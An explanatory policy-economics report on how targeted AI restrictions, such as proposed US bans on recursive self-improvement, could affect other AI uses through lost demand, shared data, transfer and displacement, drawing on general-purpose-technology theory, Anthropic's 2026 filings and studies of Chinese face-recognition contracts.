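# How spillovers between AI applications complicate targeted pauses and restrictions

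## What a targeted restriction is and how it can reach other uses

A targeted restriction on artificial intelligence (AI) is a ban, pause, tax or technical block aimed at one use or ability of the technology and meant to leave the rest alone. Several American politicians now want one against recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does the research and engineering that produces better AI. In November 2026 Rep. Greg Casar of Texas posted "Ban RSI" and called for a "skinny bill" on that subject alone, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Rep. Ro Khanna of California had already shared a summary of a wider bill. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that it would forbid models that recursively self-improve until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Brakel (2026), policy director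 of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wants companies to act sooner and called for immediate limits on RSI in *We must pressure AI companies*.

A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would target a way of doing research inside a handful of companies, but it might also slow untargeted uses such as drug discovery and payroll software. Researchers at an AI company think of a change to the way a model learns, write the code for it, test it by training a small model, read the results and keep what helped. Under RSI, the company's current model takes over more and more of those steps, and the next model is better, so it takes over even more. The companies then sell models developed this way to chemists and programmers.

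Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, a leading AI company, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the loop is the main driver of a drastic acceleration since about the summer of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the use of AI in research and development accounted for most of the acceleration, Reason reports. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, more than half of the increase comes from AI doing research, so a ban that took AI out of the research and changed nothing else would reduce the rate to below 1.5, a loss of over a quarter. This is a crude calculation for one company, and progress on well-specified tasks is quite different from progress in medicine.

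Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, a plea to the people building the most advanced models, accepts that AI will save lives but denies that this requires recursive self-improvement (RSI). He argues that society can instead put its resources into specialised models, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This argument is stronger for medicine than for software. AlphaFold does one job, and nobody had to automate AI research to build it. Software is harder to separate from AI research, because a model that writes payroll programs well will probably also write model-training scripts well. Even in medicine, the people who build specialised models now use general ones to write their software, so a restriction that weakened general models' coding could indirectly slow their work.

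### Applications, spillovers and shared inputs

An application is a particular use of AI, such as coding help, face recognition or drug discovery. A spillover is an effect of activity in one application on progress in another. It can be helpful, as when programmers' subscriptions pay for a better model that chemists then use, or harmful, as when coding companies bid up engineers' salaries until a hospital can no longer hire any. Many spillovers occur through a shared input, meaning something that several applications use, such as chips, training data, staff, a research budget, or a base model that developers adapt to different jobs.

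Economists call technologies with many such links general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, argued that a few of these seem to drive whole eras of growth, such as the steam engine and the electric motor in the past and semiconductors and computers in their own day. They wrote that many sectors use such technologies as inputs, that the technologies have room for technical improvement, and that they show "innovational complementarities", meaning that research in the sectors using a technology becomes more productive as the technology improves. For example, a better electric motor made it more worthwhile to redesign a factory. Inventive users also give the technology's makers a reason to improve it, and restricting one group of users can weaken that incentive.

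AI appears to have all three marks. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that four years ago models could barely write a sensible line of code, that they now do most of the programming at the big AI companies, and that biology, physics and mathematics have seen similar gains. This is good evidence that the abilities improved together, but weaker evidence that progress in any one of them caused progress in the others. More computing power and better training methods could have improved them all at once, in which case blocking one ability might have little effect on the others.

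A general-purpose technology, such as steam power, covers a whole field of machines, firms and know-how. A general-purpose AI model is a single trained model that serves many applications. It links them more tightly than steam power linked mills and railways, because the same numerical settings produce answers for both a chemist and a programmer. When training aimed at one ability improves another, the effect is called transfer. Some abilities are also dual-use, meaning they serve both harmless and harmful ends. The usual example is finding flaws in software, since a person must find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it.

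### Where a restriction can bite

Lawmakers can restrict a use, an ability, a model or a shared input. A restriction on a use forbids a purpose but leaves the general technology alone. The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, for example, forbids software that makes fake nude pictures of real people. A restriction on an ability forbids systems that can do a certain thing, however people use them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026, would outlaw any system that can automate AI research. A restriction on a model governs who may build, sell or run it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Stan reports that Khanna's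 bill would also regulate a shared input, the advanced chips that AI companies use.

A ban on RSI could take any of these forms, and its side effects would differ greatly between them. A ban on the use would prohibit a company from using its model to develop the model's successor. The chemists would keep their current model but wait longer for the next one. Violations would be hard to detect because the forbidden work happens on a company's own computers and looks much like other programming. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, that would let federal evaluators request developers' internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of the work completed without human review. The bill would not ban anything, but those figures would provide some of the information a regulator would need to enforce a ban on the use.

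The same ban would be easier to check if it were written against the ability, because an evaluator can test a model without monitoring how its owner uses it. But it would also cover far more, since a model that can do AI research can probably also write excellent ordinary software, and its owner would lose both. A restriction on a whole model covers all of its uses. Under the Commerce Department's order, foreign cancer researchers lost access to the same two models as foreign hackers. Restrictions on chips are broader still, because a processor that can train a dangerous model can train a weather model just as well. A general chip shortage therefore affects people who have never used the model that worried legislators.

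Lawmakers can write a rule at one level, such as models, and officials can enforce it at another, such as the chips used to train them. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI risk, describes a scheme that most participants recognised as what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban models above some threshold, for example those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Smaller models and new uses would remain legal or go to a regulator. To catch violators, governments would monitor high-performance chips and refuse to export them to countries outside the agreement.

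A slogan is also a poor guide to the level at which a restriction would apply. Headlines describe Khanna's proposal as a ban on self-improving AI, but it would also require licenses to train and deploy models. When an interviewer asked Casar how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, he pointed to the broader bill he had introduced with Sanders. That bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running, according to the sponsors' summary.

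### Four routes from one use to another

Once a restriction starts to limit the targeted use, it can affect other applications by four routes. Three of them normally slow the other uses, while the fourth, the movement of resources (displacement), can speed them up.

| Route | What happens | Expected effect on other uses | Example under a ban on RSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost demand | The restricted use stops bringing in money that helped to pay for better models and chips | Slows them | AI companies buy less computing power for automated research, and chipmakers have less reason to improve their products |
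| Lost data and code | The restricted use stops producing data, software and methods that others could reuse | Slows them | Tools for running experiments automatically stop improving |
| Lost transfer inside a model | Developers stop training one ability, and related abilities miss the gains they would have had | Usually slows them | Less training on research tasks leaves a model weaker at everyday programming |
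| Displacement | Money, staff or computing power moves to other uses, firms or countries | Speeds up the uses that receive them | Engineers turn to drug design, or take their skills to a laboratory abroad |

Training for one ability usually helps others, but it can also damage them, and stopping it would then help. The size of each effect depends on how much the restricted use was contributing. A ban on an app that earns little, produces nothing reusable and runs on a model somebody else built should have almost no effect on other uses. A restriction on AI research should have a large effect, because the whole output of that research is better AI.

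Banning one use of AI can either reduce or increase the work done on another. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 engineers, of whom 20 build tools that automate research and 80 work on medical models. If the tools make the 80 engineers 50 per cent more productive, they do the work of 120. A ban on the tools removes that gain but frees the other 20 engineers for medical work, so medical output falls to that of 100 engineers. If the tools raise productivity by only 10 per cent, the 80 do the work of 88, and the same ban raises medical output to that of 100. The break-even point is a productivity gain of 25 per cent. This assumes that the freed engineers stay and take up medical work, which is what Ralston hopes for when he writes of devoting resources to specialised models.

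Researchers displaced by a restriction might not move into permitted fields such as medicine. In the 2023 debate over an AI pause, Nora Belrose, who opposed one, predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would go to work for laboratories based in countries without a pause, and that illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries would train models remotely on hardware elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten quotes her list at length but gives no data to support the forecast. It still shows why an assessment of displacement needs to count the effects on both permitted and restricted work. When researchers move this way, medicine at home can end up no better off while the restricted work continues under worse supervision.

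Timing further complicates the signs of these effects. One objection raised in that debate to a six-month pause was that hardware would keep improving while training stopped, so companies would make up the lost progress in a single jump afterwards. If so, other applications would be delayed and then catch up quickly, and a measurement taken in the fifth month would overstate what they lost. The objection applies to bans with an end date, and Khanna's would end when safeguards exist and an agency approves.

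Some supporters of controls expect a benefit that none of the four routes covers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, is meant to ensure that the largest developers can shut down a system that gets out of control. In the announcement from Rep. Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast." He argues that customers will trust developers who can stop their agents, and that those developers will sell into riskier markets. This argument is plausible for a safety requirement but less plausible for a ban, which gives customers no controlled version of the product to trust.

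### Slower, safer, worth it

People who argue about targeted restrictions often conflate three questions: whether the restriction slows other uses, whether it reduces the risk it targets, and whether the reduction in risk justifies the slowdown.

Much of the criticism of the Sanders and Casar bill concerns the first. Reason points out that the sponsors themselves say today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and argues that by their own description the bill would outlaw systems already in use. If that reading is right, the bill would block a great deal of harmless use or progress that it wasn't aimed at. It could still make a disaster less likely, since the loss of harmless uses is no evidence that a measure fails at its purpose.

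Amodei mainly addresses the second question. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spend the time on alignment, which means making models act as people intend. He is not asking for a ban, and says that pacing does not mean halting training. His claim also depends on the delay actually happening. Belrose expected companies to exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model, for instance by building models that use fewer parameters more efficiently. A rule with such loopholes might burden harmless projects without reducing the danger.

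A restriction may also stop harmful uses and block beneficial ones at the same time. Astral Codex Ten relays a defence of heavy regulation on the ground that it fails in a predictable direction: it usually stops the bad things, and "it just also prevents good things too". Someone who accepts that description still has to decide whether to vote for the bill.

That decision requires weighing the harm from delay against the reduction in risk. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. On that view, a restriction that delayed the cures by one year would lead to roughly a year's deaths from those diseases, and its defenders would have to believe that it reduced the chance of catastrophe enough to justify them. People who share the same values can disagree about this. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, concluded that the vast majority of the differences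 between the two camps came from predictions about what would happen, and few came from values.

How much the answer to the first question matters therefore depends on what a person already believes about the risk. Ralston thinks no objection to stopping outweighs the danger, so a measured loss to medicine would do little to change his mind. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will not accept even a short delay. Evidence about spillovers is most useful to the people in between, who might accept a three-month delay to new drugs but refuse a three-year one.

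## How demand from one use pays for improvements in the others

When a government bans a use of AI, the people who paid for that use stop paying. Some of their money covered the cost of serving them, and that cost ends too. The rest helped pay for models and chips that other customers also use, so those customers may wait longer for better ones. How long they wait depends on how much the makers of models and chips cut investment when they lose sales, and on whether the remaining users also cut back.

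Bresnahan and Trajtenberg worked out this chain of reactions with semiconductors in mind. Their model has a single producer of a general-purpose technology and many application sectors, such as the makers of hearing aids, computers and cars. These sectors don't need to have anything in common except that they buy the technology.

### How the producer and its users react to each other

The producer chooses the quality of the general technology, z. For a microprocessor, z would include the number of transistors and the clock speed. Each application sector, a, chooses its own technological level, Tₐ. For a maker of personal computers, Tₐ would include the effective speed of the finished machine. In AI, z could stand for the ability of a general-purpose model, and Tₐ for the quality of the tools a drug company builds around it.

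An application sector pays a price w for each unit of the general technology. Its payoff, πₐ(w, z, Tₐ), rises with z and Tₐ and falls with w. Research that reaches the level Tₐ costs Cₐ(Tₐ), and every further step costs more than the one before. The sector therefore picks the Tₐ that makes this difference as large as possible:

πₐ(w, z, Tₐ) − Cₐ(Tₐ)

The sector improves its products until the next improvement would cost as much as it would earn. The crucial assumption, innovational complementarity, is that a higher z raises the return on an extra dollar of the sector's own research (in calculus, that the cross-derivative ∂²πₐ/∂z∂Tₐ is positive). So when z rises, further improvements become worth their cost, and the sector moves to a higher Tₐ. The sector's reaction function, Tₐ = Rₐ(z, w), gives its best Tₐ for every z and w, and it slopes upward in z.

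The producer also has a reaction function, z = R(T, c), where T is the list of all the sectors' levels and c is the cost of making one unit. The producer earns a margin of w − c on each unit and pays for the research that raises z. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that demand for the general technology responds more to quality in sectors with a higher Tₐ. An advance in any one application therefore gives the producer a reason to raise z, so R increases with every entry of T.

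Each side's progress therefore encourages the other's. The process settles at an equilibrium, a set of choices that nobody wants to change given everyone else's. Several equilibria are typically possible, some with much more innovation than others, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg study the best one.

A sector uses the general technology only while its payoff covers its research costs, so when z falls or w rises, the sector with the least to gain drops out. A ban that lowers z can therefore make the remaining applications invest less, and some may then stop using the technology, which shrinks the producer's market and lowers z again.

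### Why the market already invests too little

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that even without a ban, both sides innovate too little. They attribute this to two externalities, which are effects on other people that a decision-maker has no reason to consider.

The vertical externality is between the producer and each application. If the producer charges only what a unit costs to make, users have the right incentive to innovate, but the producer earns nothing to fund its research. If it charges every user the full value of the technology, it has the right incentive to innovate, but users gain nothing from their own improvements. At any price in between, both sides innovate less than they should.

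The horizontal externality runs between applications. When chemists find a better way to use a model, they buy more of it, which gives the producer more reason to improve it. Programmers then get a better model without having paid the chemists anything. Each group of users would like the others to spend more. The model's quality, z, is a public good for users, and each group contributes too little to it.

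The proof shows that the social optimum has a higher z, a higher Tₐ in every sector and at least as many users as the market outcome. It assumes that the producer gains no more from a small improvement in quality than all its users together do. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg admit that the producer could gain more, though they find their assumption more plausible. The assumption is less secure for AI, because their producer has no competitors and AI companies do. A company that improves its model partly to take customers from its rivals may gain more from the improvement than users as a whole do, in which case the industry could be spending too much.

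If the market does leave z below the optimum, a ban harms the remaining users more than it would if z started at the optimum. The last small improvement needed to reach the optimum is worth only what it costs, so society loses almost nothing by going without it. But when z is already too low, even a small cut gives up improvements that are worth more than they cost, and society loses the difference.

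Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model can't settle whether a ban is a good idea, because it assumes that each sector's payoff moves exactly in line with the benefit to society. Under that assumption, a telephone fraud ring that profits from AI counts for as much as a hospital with the same surplus. The model can help estimate the losses a ban would impose on everyone else, but anyone judging the ban has to estimate the harm from the banned use separately and weigh it against those losses.

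### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and they illustrate the mechanism without measuring anything. Suppose that each application sets Tₐ = mₐ·z, where mₐ is the strength of its response to better general technology. The producer sets

z = e + s·Σmₐ·Tₐ

where Σ means the sum over all applications, e is the quality the producer would reach with no demand from them, and s is the strength of its response to that demand. Putting the first equation into the second gives

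z = e / (1 − s·Σmₐ²)

This works only while s·Σmₐ² is below 1. Above that, each round of improvement would set off a larger one, and z would grow without limit.

Suppose s is 0.5, e is 40, and there are three uses, each with mₐ² = 0.4. Each use then adds 20 to e, so z is 100. If one use is banned, the producer immediately loses 20 and z drops to 80. The other two uses then scale back, adding 16 each instead of 20, and z falls to 72. They scale back again, to 14.4 each, and z falls to 68.8. It eventually settles at 66.7, a third below where it began. The two permitted uses also end up a third less advanced, since their levels are proportional to z.

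The table compares this case with two others. Each uses the value of e that makes z equal 100 before the ban, and this choice doesn't affect the percentages.

| Case | s | mₐ² of the banned use | mₐ² of each of the two other uses | First loss of z | Final loss of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal uses, responsive producer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20% | 33% |
| Small banned use, responsive producer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 5% | 11% |
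| Equal uses, unresponsive producer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4% | about 4% |

In all three cases, the final loss, as a share of z, is s·m_b² divided by (1 − s·Σmₐ²), where m_b belongs to the banned use and the sum covers only the remaining uses. The numerator is the banned use's direct contribution, and the denominator shrinks as the feedback between the producer and the remaining uses strengthens. A small use contributes little, so banning it does less damage. But the loss in the second case still more than doubles between the first round and the last, because the two large remaining uses react strongly to a worse z. When the producer is unresponsive, there is hardly any feedback, so the first-round loss is nearly the whole loss.

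The same ban thus lowers z by a third or by about a twenty-fifth, depending on s. If z would otherwise double every year, and the ban lowers its level without changing its growth rate, these losses amount to delays of about seven months, two months and three weeks. If the ban also slowed growth, the delays would lengthen for as long as the ban lasted.

The loss in quality can be much larger if a ban also drives away users in the permitted applications. Suppose, in the first case, that one of the two permitted uses is worth pursuing only while z is at least 70. The ban pushes z below 70, so that use ends too and z falls to 50, which means that banning one use out of three has halved quality. The example assumes that the money and engineers freed by the ban go unused. If they moved to the permitted uses, the loss would be smaller.

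### Military demand for early microelectronics

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's main historical example of one buyer advancing a technology for others is the US Defense Department. They write that people often credit its purchases in the 1950s and 1960s with having "built" the part of the American electronics industry that relied on microelectronics. The department was a large customer, but they put more weight on the kind of components it wanted. It would pay a great deal for components well beyond what anyone could yet make, and by promising to buy them, it took on part of the manufacturers' risk. Other customers could then benefit from the better components.

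They think the buyer could also be a private company. The Bell System, which ran most American telephones, and IBM also contributed directly to fundamental advances in microelectronics. In the nineteenth century, the railways' need for steel rails led to similar advances in materials.

This is weak evidence of how large the effect is. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg say only that military demand "may have" started the virtuous circle, and they do not estimate how good chips would have been without it. The existence of Bell and IBM makes the effect harder to estimate, because a ban on military purchases might have delayed the same advances by a few years or by many. They also say that a demanding buyer helps others only to the extent that the progress it pays for is useful elsewhere. For example, a component that works only in a missile does not help computer makers.

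The case still suggests that a use's share of sales is a poor guide to the harm its loss would do. A customer who will pay for something no model can yet do gives a developer more reason to improve its models than one who pays the same amount for last year's model. By that reasoning, a ban on the hardest programming work could do other users a lot of harm, even if that work made up only a small part of a developer's sales. A government that banned a difficult use could replace part of the lost demand by promising to buy something equally difficult but harmless, such as a model that designs new antibiotics.

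### Who pays for AI models in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers the clearest view of how this works in AI, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier. The number of business customers who each brought Anthropic more than $100,000 a year had reached 11,900, up from 950 in September 2025.

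Programming appears to be the most important single use. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, attributes Anthropic's growth mainly to adoption by businesses and to Claude Code, its programming tool. The company's annualised revenue (current sales projected over a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* also names Claude Code as the biggest driver and says that its annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion in February. That is a little over a quarter of the whole company's rate at the end of 2025, but the true share in February was probably lower because the company was growing very fast.

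These figures cannot be put straight into the model, because "business customers" is a type of buyer rather than a use. A bank that pays for Claude may use it to write software, summarise contracts and answer complaints. Some of the bank's programming will also go through general access to Claude and not be counted under Claude Code. The $2.5 billion is therefore more likely to understate programming's contribution than to overstate it.

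Anthropic spends more on computing power to improve its models than to serve customers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the company's expenses for 2025 were $9.7 billion, including computing costs of $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for serving customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covered staff and other costs, which Epoch AI could not separate. The estimate relies on press reports of the company's projections, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative. According to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers.

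Spending on research computing is the closest match in these accounts to spending on z. The match is imperfect because some of the research will help one product more than the others. But a training run that makes Claude better at programming changes the same model that the chemists use.

Suppose that a banned use had brought in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, about $3.3 billion, and had used a fifth of the computing power that served customers, at a cost of at most $0.6 billion. By a rough calculation, the ban would have left the company with at least $2.7 billion less to spend on other things. Research computing accounted for more than half, but not all, of the $8.9 billion bill, so the loss would have equalled roughly 30 to 60 per cent of the spending on research computing.

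Research would not necessarily have shrunk by nearly as much. Tully puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, enough to cover a loss of that size 45 times over. The company could fund research from these savings, so s in the worked example could be close to zero for a year or two. A smaller company with the same customers but no savings would have to cut research immediately.

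### Paying for uses that do not exist yet

Current customers cover only part of the cost of improving AI models, and investors pay the rest in the hope of future customers. Epoch AI's figures for two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026 show this.

| Company and period | Revenue | Computing power for research | Research computing as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | 0.9 |
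| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | 2.7 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | 6.8 |

For companies like Z.ai, the announcement of a restriction matters more than the sales it forbids. Losing every customer in that half-year would have removed less than a sixth of what Z.ai was spending on research computing, but a ban that persuaded its investors that the customers would never come could have removed nearly all of it.

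In a second version of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, the producer and the users take turns and look ahead. They find that difficulty in forecasting what the other side will do can slow progress in every sector. A ban with clear limits might therefore do less damage than a vague one that forbade the same things. A company that builds medical software on a general-purpose model has to guess how good the model will be in three years, and it will invest less if it also has to guess which abilities the government will ban next.

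Anthropic's research costs no longer far exceed its sales, but its plans depend even more on growth. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to calculations in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You for Epoch AI. The same analysis shows OpenAI's spending growing about threefold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed roughly $50 billion to computing power for 2026.

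Anthropic's spending commitments for later years are far larger. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that an amended version of the company's prospectus lists more than $895 billion of planned spending. About $448 billion of that is due before the end of 2030, or around $107 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, which would not cover these commitments even before staff costs. Customers mostly pay for what they use, and many have no long-term contract. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already slipped back into an operating loss.

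How quickly a ban would affect other users depends partly on these contracts. Tully examined seven of them, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic must pay 70 per cent of that amount even if it has no customers for the capacity. If a ban removed a large use tomorrow, the data centres would still open, and the company would look for something else to run in them. For a while, computing power might be easier to get for the permitted uses. The cut would come later, when the company signed smaller contracts for the next generation of chips, or sooner if it ran out of money.

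Some of the spending is easier to stop. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, a Chinese news item on Anthropic's filings, reports that the third-quarter bill included $5 billion of short-term commitments, at prices well above those in multi-year deals. A company that lost customers would presumably drop those commitments first.

A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would affect investors' expectations more directly than a ban on any ordinary product. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a long review of the company's prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes RSI as the core of the business plan and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A ban that bound every developer equally would remove much of this fear of falling behind. It would also remove some of the growth that investors are counting on to pay for $895 billion of commitments, and that loss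 would affect chemists and programmers too.

### How a buyer can tie uses together

In the analysis so far, a restriction has removed demand for one use and harmed the others only by lowering z. A large buyer can link the uses much more directly by refusing to buy for any of them unless it can buy for all of them, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic in 2026.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still contained two targeted restrictions, which prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to describe what followed. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei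 and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The order covered the products as a whole, so it would have applied to clerical work and ordinary programming as well as the two uses in dispute. It could also affect business outside the department, because the risk the government described included contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation among the possible results of the government's actions and attitudes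 towards it.

Anthropic has so far lost its challenge to the exclusion. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk under a 2018 procurement law. The court denied both petitions for review, Bot Mutiny reports.

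Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

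In the worked example, a buyer who ties uses together can turn a small restriction into a large one. If the forbidden use has mₐ² = 0.1, losing it lowers z by 11 per cent. If the buyer responds by also withdrawing one of the two larger uses, only one use is left and z falls by 45 per cent. Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, after the removal order, and to $17 billion in the third. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but the whole business evidently did not depend on the Pentagon.

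The Pentagon could also buy from Anthropic's competitors, so the dispute may have reduced demand for the AI industry as a whole very little. A single company that refuses to supply a use risks losing the buyer's other business to a less scrupulous rival. If a law instead forbade every developer to supply that use, the buyer could not get it from a rival, so threatening to switch would no longer work.

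## How data and code from one use improve others

Some customers give a developer data as well as money. When a police force hires a company to recognise faces in street video, the company may receive millions of images that it could not have collected itself, and can use them to train software for shops. A ban on the police work would deprive the shops of that benefit, even if another buyer made up the lost revenue.

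### Inputs that several uses can share

A company can train two products on the same picture, because training one doesn't use the picture up. It can also copy a trained algorithm, such as one that matches faces between cameras, into a new product at almost no cost. But an engineer who spends a week on police software cannot spend the same week on shop software. A government contract can therefore help a company's commercial work by bringing in data and hinder it by taking up staff, an effect economists call crowding-out.

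Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, put both effects into a model of a company that makes commercial software (c) and government software (g). Its output of each is

q_c = F_c(d_g, d_p, s, n_c; X, C)

q_g = F_g(d_g, d_p, s, n_g; X, C)

Government data (d_g), private data (d_p) and other shared inputs (s), such as tools for handling large datasets, have the same values in both equations. Engineers and equipment are entered separately, as n_c for those used only on commercial software and n_g for those used only on government software. X stands for the company's characteristics, and C for everything about the contract except its data.

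Suppose that two identical companies win contracts that differ only in how much government data they provide. The difference in commercial output, per unit of extra data, is

Δq_c/Δd_g = ∂F_c/∂d_g + (∂F_c/∂d_p)(Δd_p/Δd_g) + (∂F_c/∂s)(Δs/Δd_g) + (∂F_c/∂n_c)(Δn_c/Δd_g)

Here ∂F_c/∂d_g is the direct gain from training commercial products on the extra data, and the other terms are indirect effects. A company that learns to manage huge datasets raises its s, which adds to the gain. If government data replaces private data, or police work draws engineers away, then d_p or n_c falls and the gain shrinks. The total could be positive, zero or negative, so researchers have to measure it to find its sign.

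### Police contracts and commercial software in China

Beraja and colleagues measured these spillovers in China's face-recognition industry. They identified 7,837 companies and searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those the companies had won. In one such contract, a police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. Chinese companies must register new software with a ministry, so the researchers could count each company's releases. They trained a program to sort the releases by intended customer, with a median accuracy of 72 per cent.

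They used surveillance cameras as a proxy for the amount of data in a contract. A contract counted as data-rich if the police agency's prefecture, an administrative area below the province, had more than the median number of recently bought high-resolution cameras per resident. Otherwise it counted as data-scarce.

Companies that won contracts were older, had more capital and had already released more software than those that did not, so the researchers used a triple-difference design rather than comparing the two groups directly. They compared each company's releases before and after its first police contract, set that change against the trend among other companies in the same months, and then compared the changes after data-rich and data-scarce contracts. The last comparison cancels out advantages that every police contract brings, such as prestige or steady income. The remaining difference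 is the effect of the extra data, provided that companies with data-rich and data-scarce contracts would otherwise have developed alike.

| Time since first police contract | Commercial products added after a data-scarce contract | Further commercial products after a data-rich contract | Government products added after a data-scarce contract | Further government products after a data-rich contract |
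|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 5.8 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

After three years, a data-rich contract had led to about 1.9 more commercial products than a data-scarce one, a 20.2 per cent increase on the pre-contract level. The standard error implies a range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. Companies with data-rich contracts also made 2.9 more products for the government, so the extra data increased their commercial output by more than any loss from the additional government work.

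The researchers checked several other explanations for these figures. The two groups of companies had similar levels and trends of output before their contracts, which is evidence against the idea that data-rich contracts went to companies already growing faster. The estimate also barely changed when the researchers allowed older, better-funded or more productive companies to follow a different path. Because areas with many cameras might be richer or ask for different work, the researchers also adjusted for the contract's value, local income per head and the tasks in the contract's text. This did not change the result.

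A police contract might also advertise a company's quality to other customers. To test this, Beraja and colleagues looked only at companies whose parent group had already won a government contract through another subsidiary, so that customers had less to learn from a new contract. They still found the effect, and found it again when they excluded contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections might be worth most, and contracts with governments in a company's home province.

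The companies seem to have benefited directly from the footage or the algorithms trained on it, and not just from practice in handling data. After data-rich contracts they did release more tools for storing and moving data, which they could reuse elsewhere. But adjusting for how much each company stood to gain from such tools hardly changed the estimate. The researchers do not try to separate the benefit of the footage from that of the algorithms.

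### Contracts that follow unrest

These results do not show whether the whole industry gained, because a company with a police contract might have taken customers or engineers from its rivals. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *AI-tocracy* with contracts that police agencies signed after local unrest. They called a contract politically motivated if its prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter.

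In the two years after its first such contract, a company released about ten more products than it otherwise would have, about five of them commercial. Unrest might be more common in fast-growing places, where software companies would have done well anyway, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only unrest they could predict from the weather. They still found a gain of 3.7 commercial products.

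Beraja and colleagues also compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, in places with similar unrest. Police contracts led to 5.5 more commercial products. When they adjusted for company size and contract value, this fell to 2.0 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. When they used unrest predicted from the weather, the adjusted figure was 1.6 and was distinguishable from zero. They argue that the adjustment removes too much, since money is one of the ways a contract helps. That is reasonable, but the unadjusted figures therefore mix the effect of data with the effect of demand.

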